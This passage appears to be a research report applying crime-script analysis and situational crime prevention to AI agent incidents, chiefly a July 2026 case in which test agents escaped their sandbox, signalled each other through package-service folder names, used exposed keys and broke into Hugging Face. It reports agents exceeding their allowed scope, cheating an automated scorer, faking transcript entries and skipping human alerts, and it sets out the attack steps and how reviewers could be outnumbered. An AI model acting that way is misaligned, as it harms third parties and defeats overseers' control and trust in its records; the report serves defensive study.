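The earliest of these cases is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which the attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* makes the strongest claim about the agent's autonomy, that it both orchestrated and executed the campaign. The agent recorded its progress in files, which let it continue from one phase to the next. The first signs came from the traffic to and from Claude Code, but the attack was visible only in aggregate,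 so a developer that checks requests one at a time could miss a similar attack.

The table shows who did what in the four kinds of attack.

| Case | What people did | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Web-shell campaigns | Set the goal, broke in through a website, made strategic decisions | Explored the network, stole credentials, gained privileges, moved between computers, reported back |
| Google's September case | Broke into the cloud system, assembled the agents | Scanned for and harvested credentials, fixed errors, changed internet addresses |
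| ARTEX | Chose the target and objective | Planned the tasks and carried them out, in some cases from first access to data theft |
| Espionage campaign | Launched the operation | Coordinated and carried out the attack, picked out the most valuable data |

People did less in the ARTEX attacks than in the web-shell campaigns, but they still chose the target. They also had to supply an AI model, since ARTEX doesn't include one. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that, according to Amazon, some groups got this access by stealing keys to AI models, then used those keys to run agents that searched for more keys. Access to a model is therefore a prop in the script. A provider can take it away by cancelling a stolen key, but the attacker may be able to switch to another model, because ARTEX works with many. The FBI found that attackers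 mostly chose low-cost DeepSeek models, which showed no observable guardrails when a request looked like security testing.

### What the two groups have in common

The incidents differ most clearly in where the agents start. The fitness assistant and the agents in the UK institute's test already had legitimate access, whereas in the criminal cases the person or the agent had to break in first. A company can't narrow the permissions of an outsider's agent, so it has to rely on its defences at the point of entry.

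The goals in these incidents also differ. The fitness assistant saw removing a stranger as a way to get its user into a class, while the ARTEX operators wanted the data itself. Telling an agent more clearly which means are forbidden might help in the first situation, but it would not stop an operator who wants the harm.

The early steps after entry are much more alike. Agents in both groups explored what they could reach, looked for a flaw or a credential, and tried another method when one failed. The OpenAI model looking for a county's earnings data used an exposed access key, and the agents in Google's case harvested thousands of credentials. A company that removes exposed keys makes both scripts harder to carry out, even if it doesn't know which one it faces. Likewise, the rule that would have protected the stranger's fitness class would also stop a person who cancels bookings out of malice.

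The target of an attack may not know at first what the agent was told to do. Server logs can record the agent's actions, but its instructions may exist only on someone else's computer. *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September 2026, while an investigation was still under way, that an agent had probed a Spanish company for weaknesses before reaching files and data.

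An agent's tools also matter in both groups. Irregular, an AI security company, ran experiments in which agents took offensive actions, and concluded that agents are more likely to do so when they can freely write and run code or system commands. Criminals need these general-purpose tools for an attack, but removing them would also make agents much less useful for legitimate programming.

### Why the record is incomplete

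Disclosure is mostly voluntary. METR relies largely on public reports and can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose. Of its 44 cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. The catalogue doesn't show whether Anthropic's models overstep more often or Anthropic publishes more, so using it to rank developers would risk penalizing the most open one.

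Most of the evidence on criminal use comes from companies that sell protection against it. Their work gives them access to real intrusions but also a reason to stress the danger. Cisco Talos, for instance, considers it highly likely that these frameworks will go on to steal data and launch ransomware autonomously. An analyst should keep this forecast separate from the steps investigators have observed. IT Brew noted in its coverage of another Unit 42 case that AI attacks were still rare.

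Counting tools is a poor way to estimate the number of attacks. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and 24 November 2026. Many belonged to researchers and authorised testers, and a panel that moved to a new server was counted twice. The figure shows how fast the software spread, including after its developer withdrew it in October, but gives little indication of the number of victims.

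Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* counts seven incidents between November 2025 and August 2026, but some involved agents that people deployed for attacks and others involved agents that escaped containment. The total may help show a trend, but anyone writing a crime script has to separate the two kinds.

Some cases come to light only because the attacker or the agent made a mistake. breached.company, a security news site, describes a case in which the agent accidentally put its operator's working files on the public internet. In those files, Unit 42 found target lists, access keys and the agent's logs. They give an unusually full view of an attack, but careful operators won't leave such a record. A script based on attacks by careless operators may therefore make agents look easier to detect than they are.

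Failed attempts are even harder to find. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its evaluations to be cheating, included only those it found most interesting, and thinks there were probably more attempts that didn't succeed. These failures would help with prevention because they show which obstacles work. The Cairn campaign is a partial exception, since Unit 42 counted at least 19 targets but found access or data retrieval at only 10. Learning what protected the others, if anything did, may help a defender more than another account of a successful theft.

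METR sorted the incidents into tiers, then used Claude Opus 4.7 to place each one within its tier by how hard it would have been for a person to achieve the same thing or discover the deception. Seven of the incidents come from Opus 4.7's own system card, so the model may have graded its own conduct. For a crime script, the sequence of actions matters more than the exact score, and METR publishes transcripts of the incidents from its own evaluations, which readers can check.

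## Where could the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion have been stopped?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI's best chance to prevent the break-in came on 27 June, when its staff traced suspicious network activity to a run of the same test and let the run continue. Both companies also had later chances, but they had less time to use them as the attack went on.

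The fullest accounts of the intrusion are OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with the messages the agents sent each other.

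### The test environment

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks that measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the target program protects. Each agent had instructions to use only one specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

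Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet connection, but it could install software from an internal copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. OpenAI had set up this service partly so that agents would not need to contact outside websites. But the agents shared one copy, which did not keep their activity separate. An agent with permission to install packages could also create folders, so it could leave messages for other agents in folder names.

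OpenAI's later review found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing both became more common during training runs that contributed to the research model. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward for a correct answer. In Cornish's universal script, picking up these habits was part of the model's preparation. Checking how agents had earned their rewards might have exposed the cheating before anyone gave the model a hacking test.

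### The script in eight scenes

The table divides the attack into eight scenes, with dates in UTC. Some of the interruptions are changes the companies made afterwards, and others are inferred from what each scene needed to succeed.

| Scene | Date | What it required | Visible signal | Possible interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Blocked task | 7–8 July | A task the agent could not finish as intended, and a large budget for trying | Long runs without progress | Let agents report that a task is impossible, then stop |
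| 2. Probing | 8 July | A shared service within reach | Unusual requests to the package service | Give each agent its own fixed set of packages |
| 3. Contact with other agents | 8 July | A place where one agent could write and others could read | Large numbers of folders with messages as names | Stop agents from creating folders |
| 4. Outbound access | 8–9 July | A flaw in a service with an internet connection | The package service contacting unrelated websites | Cut the service's connection to the internet |
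| 5. Exposed credentials | 10 July | Working access keys that people had left in public | A burst of checks on keys from unrelated accounts | Search for exposed keys and cancel them |
| 6. Entry to Hugging Face | 11 July | A system that processed uploaded datasets and also held secrets | A data-processing program revealing its own settings or running system commands | Process uploads on a system that holds no secrets |
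| 7. Wider access | 11–12 July | More keys within reach, and an account with too many permissions | Alerts from several security tools | Narrow the account's permissions and page staff at once |
| 8. Data removal | 11–13 July | A route out through public services | Encrypted files appearing in public datasets | Restrict outgoing traffic and cancel stolen keys |

The scenes overlapped. Some agents reached an outside website at 00:06 on 8 July, about 16 hours before the first message of the July run appeared in the package service. Others began downloading private datasets on the morning of 11 July, before any agent could run commands on Hugging Face's systems. Because the agents shared their results, an agent could also start in the middle of the script. One that joined the attack on 11 July didn't need to find an exposed key or a way out of its sandbox, since others had already found both.

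The package service was the most useful place to interrupt the July attack. Agents probed it, left messages in it and used it to reach the internet, so three of the eight scenes took place there. After the incident, OpenAI blocked the research environment's access to the service and then removed it from that environment. If OpenAI had done this in June, the agents would have needed another place to leave messages and another route to the internet. They might have found them, because agents in other runs had reached the internet in May through a separate web service that OpenAI provided.

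Contact between the agents sped up the attack, although the attack may not have depended on it. The main message board began when one agent concluded that its task was impossible and asked the others for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR judged that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it had run for a long time.

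*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a later attempt to reproduce the incident, partly supports this account. It found that agents began coordinating once a single line in their configuration listed a shared message board. But none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so no keys were shared. Agents may therefore start communicating easily without always sharing credentials. An agent can also find a key by itself, as one did on 13 May when it used an exposed Hugging Face token to look for a missing file. Separating the agents would probably have made the July attack smaller and slower, but it might not have prevented a break-in.

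Hugging Face could also have interrupted the attack at the fifth scene. The agents found 14 working user keys in a public dataset on its platform, and all 14 allowed them to upload files. In May, other agents had found six exposed keys for the same platform. Hugging Face could have searched for exposed keys, and the users who published the keys could have cancelled them at any time. With the keys cancelled, the agents would still have had internet access, but they would have needed other accounts to upload the datasets they used to get into Hugging Face's systems.

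### Scale and speed

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that began on 7 July. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of the worker systems that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face recovered a record of roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's 27 July report. The agents took 7,677 of those actions on 11 July. They reached five datasets containing solutions to ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym. They also read an internal database, although network records ruled out bulk copying from it. Hugging Face found no changes to its customers' models, datasets or software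 packages.

The early scenes gave defenders the most time. The agents first reached the internet about 76 hours before they extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July. They took another eleven and a half hours to run their own commands there. OpenAI reports that they then went from one worker system to administrative access across several clusters (groups of linked computers) in under 13 hours. According to Hugging Face's timeline, they used an administrator-level credential sooner, at 22:43 that evening, less than seven hours after their first command.

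Other agents joined quickly once the attack looked promising. About 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part when one confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's internal files, and that share soon rose above 90%. Someone watching the board early on 11 July would have seen a minority of the agents attacking, but by the afternoon almost all of them were involved.

The largest interruption may have been an accident. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, and all 11 main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face recorded 3,892 actions on 12 July, about half the previous day's total, but the remaining agents still copied source code early on 13 July. Losing the coordinators may have weakened the attack, but by then the group had shared the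 credentials and methods it needed.

Hugging Face cut the agents' access on 13 July, and the last recorded action came at 14:14, more than 57 hours after the first leak of internal data.

### Four warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI missed four chances to notice the problem between May and July. The reasons differed, so a more sensitive alarm would not have prevented all four misses.

**Around 26 May**, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. Both were among the main elements of the July attack, which happened more than six weeks later. OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told or what it did next. It admits in its report that such behaviour doesn't always fit existing categories of safety or security incident, and promises rules on what staff must escalate and who should respond. This suggests that the team had no clear place to report what it saw.

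On 27 June, a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program checks which network services it can reach. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and a way into the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Detection had worked, and the responders understood much of what was happening. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice, but a plausible one is that people expect a hacking test to produce suspicious traffic. The responders may also have underestimated the danger because they didn't know that agents had gained administrator control of the package service the day before. OpenAI's account doesn't mention anyone finding this until 5 July.

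SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, describes a post-mortem of the incident that recommends giving agents a named human owner and granting the authority to shut them down in advance. Those measures would have made the decision on 27 June easier. But if OpenAI had restarted the test without changing the conditions that led to the problem, stopping that run would only have postponed it.

**5 July.** Heavy use by the agents made the package service unavailable late on 4 July, and an alert followed the next day. Responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and blocked the route the agents had used. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents soon had a message board again.

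OpenAI treated the incident as a software flaw. Fixing the flaw was necessary, but the agents still had the same kind of tasks and still shared a service where they could leave messages. Responders had identified this message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it at the time or understand the importance of contact between agents.

At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual account activity. Hugging Face had already cut off the intruders, so the alert could only limit further damage inside OpenAI. Staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from an OpenAI store and gained control of one of the machines running the package service. An agent also solved its assigned hacking task three minutes before the shutdown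 began.

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents had carried out the attack. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts how OpenAI made the connection. On 20 July it asked for help cancelling Hugging Face credentials that its investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

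The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, as did the fastest part of the break-in. Neither company blames weekend staffing, but both have changed how they call people in. OpenAI's most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and Hugging Face wants a serious signal to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The agents might have raised the alarm, but none did. Many recognised the attack was outside their task, and one wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR's scan found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person. Some thought reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no way to do it.

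Agents sometimes raised concerns with each other. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access and asked the group for its consent. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. Such objections might have had more effect if the agents had a clear way to contact a person, although most agents that expressed doubts continued the attack.

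### Signals at Hugging Face

Several of Hugging Face's security tools also detected parts of the attack while it was happening, according to noze, but nobody raised the priority of the alerts or connected them in time. The company eventually caught the intrusion by connecting these signals. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses AI to separate serious alerts from routine ones.

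An ordinary mistake in access permissions made the seventh scene much worse. A shared service account was in a group with full control over Hugging Face's clusters, so one stolen credential gave access to several of them. A defender could have corrected this mistake long before the attack without knowing anything about AI agents. The agents would still have got in, but they would have needed more steps to gain the same level of access, which would have given Hugging Face more time.

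The agents' speed also made the attack harder to investigate. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the record of the attack, but the leading commercial models refused because the record contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. Setting up such a model in advance saves defenders time during an attack, when a few hours can make a large difference.

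### What would OpenAI's current monitoring have caught?

OpenAI now uses AI to monitor the reasoning and actions of agents in its training runs and tests. OpenAI says that if this system had been running in July, it would have detected the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Monitoring the agents' reasoning could plausibly have helped stop the intrusion. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents before the incident, but had paid less attention to research workloads. The July agents often wrote openly about cheating and about exceeding their task, which a monitor could have detected. They tried hard to fool the automated scorer but rarely reasoned about hiding from people.

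More than a day is enough time to stop a test, but it may not have been enough to protect everyone. By the morning of 9 July, almost two days before the first leak from Hugging Face, agents had run code in a sandbox that another organisation's customer was renting. OpenAI doesn't say exactly when its monitor would have raised the alarm, so the claim doesn't show that the earlier victim would have escaped.

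Staff also have to act when they are paged. On 27 June, they received an alert, understood that agents were misusing the package service and let the test continue. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts may therefore be the more important change, because staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The 27 June alert was not false, so under this rule the responders would have been expected to pause the run.

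OpenAI's second claim is about auto-review, a feature of its coding product Codex in which another model checks an agent's riskier actions before they take effect. The reviewer can block an action or ask the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments on transcripts from the attack, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every transcript tested.

A reviewer that catches most dangerous actions may be good enough against one agent but much too weak against hundreds that share results. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions and misses the rest at random, and an attack needs five such actions in a row. A single agent that tries each action once has a 0.1⁵ chance of completing all five, or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose 100 agents try each step and share any success. The chance that at least one passes a given step is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%, so the group will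 almost certainly complete the attack.

Those 500 attempts would also produce about 450 flags. A reviewer that only blocks individual actions would slow the group down, but someone who responded to the first few flags could stop it. Real misses would not be random, since a reviewer that overlooks an action once may overlook it every time. The agents could then pass on whatever had worked, which would help them further.

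The reviewer might also miss the third scene. It checks actions that need elevated permissions, but an agent could post on the message board with the ordinary permission to install packages. OpenAI doesn't say which kinds of action its reviewer flagged or how many transcripts it tested.

The usual hacking filters would also have flagged the agents' work as unsafe, but turning them on would have defeated the purpose of a test of hacking ability. Reasoning monitors and action reviewers suit such a test better if they can distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anything else.

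Hindsight makes both of OpenAI's claims look stronger than they are. Its staff tested the tools on an attack they had already studied in detail, and they knew which behaviour mattered. In June, a monitor would have had to pick out the same behaviour among tens of thousands of agents, many of which were cheating in less harmful ways. OpenAI doesn't report a false alarm rate, and staff who get too many false alarms may start to dismiss alerts. The models' visible reasoning may also become less informative over time. Lemieux and Abouzeid point to experiments in which penalising models for what they wrote in their reasoning made it harder to monitor.

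OpenAI also has an interest in showing that it can solve the problem with tools it already has, one of which it recommends to customers. No outsider has confirmed the two claims. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, and METR's investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's account, although METR says that, apart from the redactions the account describes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and they found that some agents had altered parts of their own records.

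*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's report on the incident for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. The omission matters most for 27 June, because the on-call staff's reasoning would help explain why the test continued.

OpenAI also describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including tasks that looked impossible, persistent agents and messages between them. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) replies that none of these is unusual. OpenAI's own timeline supports this, since it shows that agents facing blocked tasks had left each other messages and reached the internet in May. After 27 June, OpenAI had little reason to call the combination unexpected.

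OpenAI had little to gain from the admissions in its report, which makes them more convincing than its claims about new tools. The company discloses that staff let the test continue in June and accepts that early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's plan also includes changes to training, monitoring and incident response.

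### Did the agents want the answers?

OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Willison (2026) had given the same explanation on 22 July, a day after OpenAI disclosed its role. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked.

According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, because the flags followed a predictable formula. This took them less than four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the investigation. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore looked for ways to make a stolen flag seem legitimate. Hugging Face might hold records of other agents' attempts, which could contain clues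 about the scorer.

The agents were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI's version accepted any correct flag without checking the method. EHO Musings, a newsletter, quotes a later OpenAI statement that calls the episode a "failed metagame" and says, "The agents did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score". That statement is closer to METR's account than to the simple story of stolen answers.

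To test the explanation, METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer or its code, and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When the classifying agents had to choose one main motive for each attacker, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

These figures support METR's view, but less strongly than the 60–30 split suggests. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and it warns that the two motives were often hard to separate. An agent could want another agent's record because it contained a solution, or because it showed how the scorer had treated that solution. Many attackers had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful to the group. The five datasets of solutions that the agents reached don't settle the question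 either, because what an agent took is weak evidence of why it wanted it. Separating action from motive is a basic part of Lemieux and Abouzeid's method.

What OpenAI could have done before the attack began depends on the agents' goal. If they were looking for answers, moving the solutions out of reach would have removed the main reward. If they were trying to learn how the scorer worked, OpenAI could have told them that it checked only the flag. Many would then probably have submitted their calculated flags, which would have ruined the test results but given them much less reason to attack another company.

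From the fifth scene onwards, the motive makes little difference, because the agents needed a working key to a Hugging Face account either way.

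## Which prevention techniques made for human offenders work on agents?

Cancelling an access key stops an agent from using it, whatever the agent's goal. Other crime prevention measures depend on how the offender reacts. A warning sign, for example, doesn't stop a burglar who ignores it, and whether an AI agent would respond to one has to be tested.

*Overcoming the insider* (Willison and Siponen, 2009) had already extended such measures from street crime to employees who misuse company computers. Unlike a burglar, an employee is given access, learns the necessary skills on the job, and can see from colleagues' habits where security is weak. In the invoice fraud that illustrates Cornish's universal script, a local council had given different employees access to different parts of the payment system. But they left their computers unlocked, so one of them could wait for the office to empty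 and use every machine. Willison and Siponen suggested a second safeguard in case the first fails, such as computers that lock automatically when idle.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares AI models with human insiders because both can misuse access that their organisation granted. OpenAI's agents did this in May 2026, when they built their first message board with credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing software, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw. The comparison is weaker for motives. Some prevention techniques rely on what an employee has to lose, such as a salary, a reputation and perhaps their liberty.

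### The 25 techniques

Criminologists began with 8 prevention techniques and had 16 by 1997. *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions* (Cornish and Clarke, 2003) expanded the list to 25 in reply to a critique by Richard Wortley. Earlier versions mostly treated situations as opportunities for people already prepared to offend. Wortley argued that a situation can also make someone want to offend, through provocation, pressure from other people or a cue that makes the act seem acceptable. Cornish and Clarke thought this applied to a small share of crime, but they added a group of techniques for reducing provocations.

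The human examples in the table come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*. The agent equivalents are adaptations, and some techniques could have more than one equivalent. "Guidance" means a change to an agent's task, instructions or training, as distinct from monitoring, friction or a capability limit.

| Family | Technique | Human example | Possible equivalent for agents | Type |
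|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Increase effort** | 1. Harden targets | Steering locks | Patch software that agents can reach | Friction |
| | 2. Control access | Electronic entry cards | Give each agent narrow permissions | Capability limit |
| | 3. Screen exits | Tickets needed to leave | Require approval to send data out | Friction |
| | 4. Deflect offenders | Street closures | Run agents in separate environments | Capability limit |
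| | 5. Control tools | Limits on spray paint sales | Remove command-line access if the task doesn't need it | Capability limit |
| **Increase risks** | 6. Extend guardianship | Neighbourhood watch | Have a second model check risky actions | Monitoring |
| | 7. Assist natural surveillance | Better street lighting | Keep agents' reasoning readable | Monitoring |
| | 8. Reduce anonymity | Taxi driver IDs | Give each agent its own credentials | Monitoring |
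| | 9. Use place managers | Two clerks in a shop | Name a safety lead in a team of agents | Monitoring |
| | 10. Strengthen formal surveillance | Burglar alarms | Page security staff when an agent crosses a boundary | Monitoring |
| **Reduce rewards** | 11. Conceal targets | Unmarked bullion trucks | Keep test answers out of view | Capability limit |
| | 12. Remove targets | Removable car radios | Keep secrets off machines that process uploads | Capability limit |
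| | 13. Identify property | Property marking | Plant decoy keys that raise an alarm | Monitoring |
| | 14. Disrupt markets | Checks on pawn shops | Watch for places where agents share stolen keys | Monitoring |
| | 15. Deny benefits | Ink tags on clothes | Give no reward in training for a cheated answer | Guidance |
| **Reduce provocations** | 16. Reduce frustration and stress | Efficient queues | Repair or withdraw impossible tasks | Guidance |
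| | 17. Avoid disputes | Fixed cab fares | Say which of two conflicting instructions wins | Guidance |
| | 18. Reduce emotional arousal | Bans on racial slurs | Leave shutdown threats out of prompts | Guidance |
| | 19. Neutralise peer pressure | "It's OK to say No" | Train agents to resist requests from unverified agents | Guidance |
| | 20. Discourage imitation | Quick repair of vandalism | Delete shared descriptions of successful cheats | Capability limit |
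| **Remove excuses** | 21. Set rules | Rental agreements | Write a safety specification for the whole team | Guidance |
| | 22. Post instructions | "Private Property" signs | State which systems are out of bounds | Guidance |
| | 23. Alert conscience | Roadside speed displays | Repeat the rule just before a risky action | Guidance |
| | 24. Assist compliance | Litter bins | Provide an approved way to request missing files | Guidance |
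| | 25. Control drugs and alcohol | Breathalysers in pubs | No clear equivalent | – |

Nine of the 25 techniques are guidance, and eight of those nine belong to the last two families. A security team that considered only monitoring, friction and capability limits would miss them.

### Effort

A steering lock may stop a thief because he can't break it, or because breaking it takes so long that he gives up. A lock can also stop an agent that can't break it, but agents seem unlikely to give up just because breaking it takes a long time.

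In the ExploitGym tests, OpenAI gave agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its public products allow. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the unsanctioned message board. A smaller budget should therefore prevent some of this behaviour. But it would also make the test less informative, since OpenAI chose large budgets to find out what its models could do at their best.

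According to METR, a few long runs had a large influence. The agent that started the main message board discovered that it could create folders in the package service, worked for seven more hours before concluding that its task was impossible, and then posted a request for ideas. About ten hours later, it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which sent roughly 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. A six-hour limit would have ended the first run before it asked for help, although other agents had already opened a less popular board elsewhere.

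Agents also took more risks when their budgets were nearly gone. Some agents recruited others that had little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but might teach the group something about the automated scorer. The end of a long run may therefore need closer monitoring than the beginning.

Delay did not discourage every agent. When Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, one agent took an error message to mean that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another found that its access had expired and also decided to wait. A car thief waiting at a closed barrier risks being noticed and has other things to do, while these agents had only their task. If an agent's budget is measured in reasoning rather than hours, waiting may use very little of it. Delay is still useful when it gives staff time to respond,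 but a defender shouldn't expect it to make the agent give up.

### Risk

Clarke's 1983 definition of situational crime prevention, which the policing guide *Refresher* reproduces, refers to risks "as perceived by a wide range of offenders". A camera with no film can deter a thief who believes it works. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 40*, offenders worry more about being caught than about the consequences, so situational prevention tries to raise the risk of capture without changing the punishment.

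The July agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained a flag. This belief worked somewhat like a dummy security camera, and many agents held back a correct flag because of it. Some warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flags, because a transcript that contained one would count as evidence.

The expected check deterred the agents in that narrow sense. But they responded by looking for ways to make a cheated answer appear legitimate. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% faked some entries, so that the transcript showed one command when the computer had run another. All the fakes METR found were small tests, but better fakes would be harder to find.

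The threat of disqualification also gave agents no reason to avoid further violations once they believed that they could no longer pass. Agents that had already seen a calculated flag believed this and called themselves "poisoned". Recruiters used this belief to persuade them to take risks for the group, since they had no score left to protect.

Ozer and Nti tested the effect on coding agents of a notice that a human auditor would review their work after the task, and found no reliable effect. The agents had no evident stake in that review. The July agents were aiming for high scores, which may be why an imaginary check affected them more than the explicit notice affected the coding agents. This explanation is tentative because the two cases involved different models and tasks.

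*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared punishment with prevention in a simulated town. The agents could move around, talk, work and vote, but also punch one another, steal and set fire to buildings. All of them ran on a Grok model, because a Grok population had been the most violent in an earlier version of the simulation. Under strict prevention, a rule checked each action and blocked any crime before it took effect. It blocked 341 attempted crimes in 18 runs, and no crimes succeeded.

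In other runs, agents could commit crimes, but other agents could report them and the town punished the offender. Punishment did not change the offender's behaviour. In the study that let agents report from anywhere, the median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Offenders also took revenge on the agents who reported them.

This evidence against punishment comes mostly from one agent, whose prompt encouraged crime. It committed at least 86% of the crimes in that study and received 54 of the 57 punishments. The other agents may have responded more to punishment. A signed record of every action proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% when the town relied on witnesses, and crime was lower with the record in four of five paired comparisons. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the record system they tested, although they registered their studies in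 advance and published the data.

In a test that signed every action but enforced no rule, crime stayed at its original level. A log alone is therefore a poor deterrent. It is useful because it helps someone stop the agent, and it can do that even if the agent doesn't know or care about it. A shopkeeper may want thieves to notice the camera, but a developer has less to gain from telling agents how it monitors them, and the July agents' work on faking transcripts suggests that telling them could be harmful. However, those agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too.

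### Who looks after the whole system?

Several of the risk techniques rely on ordinary people to notice trouble and act on it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this for each other. Its experiments concern neglect of safety rather than attacks, but agents in an attack also have to decide whether a problem outside their own task is theirs to handle.

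In one experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between missing too many cases and exceeding the budget. The test set had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so the average cost was at least (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient.

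Srinivasan and colleagues gave the same programming job either to one agent or to a team of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for two weaker ones. Agents in teams finished their own parts without any of them taking charge of the complete program, and they were less likely to test it, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it.

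More surveillance did not reliably bring the team back to the single agent's level. The measures tested were having agents review each other's work, telling reviewers to look for safety problems, and giving the team a group chat. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable approach combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. Across the five models, it raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points over the ordinary team, compared with 26 for the lead alone and 15 for the specification alone.

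The lead seems to have worked by prompting checks. Testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it accounted for about 76% of the lead's benefit in the sepsis experiment, but only 6% of the document's. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work. An AI model labelled these behaviours after being given each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. In a second experiment, in which agents built a news recommender, the same behaviours explained the gap less clearly, and Mythos Preview's team did almost as well as the single agent.

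All the agents in these experiments were Claude models that shared a legitimate goal. The July agents also gave some agents in their group authority over the others, and those coordinators organised the attack. A safety lead is useful only if it accepts the safety aim, so a developer still needs a person or a separate monitor that can overrule it.

### Rewards

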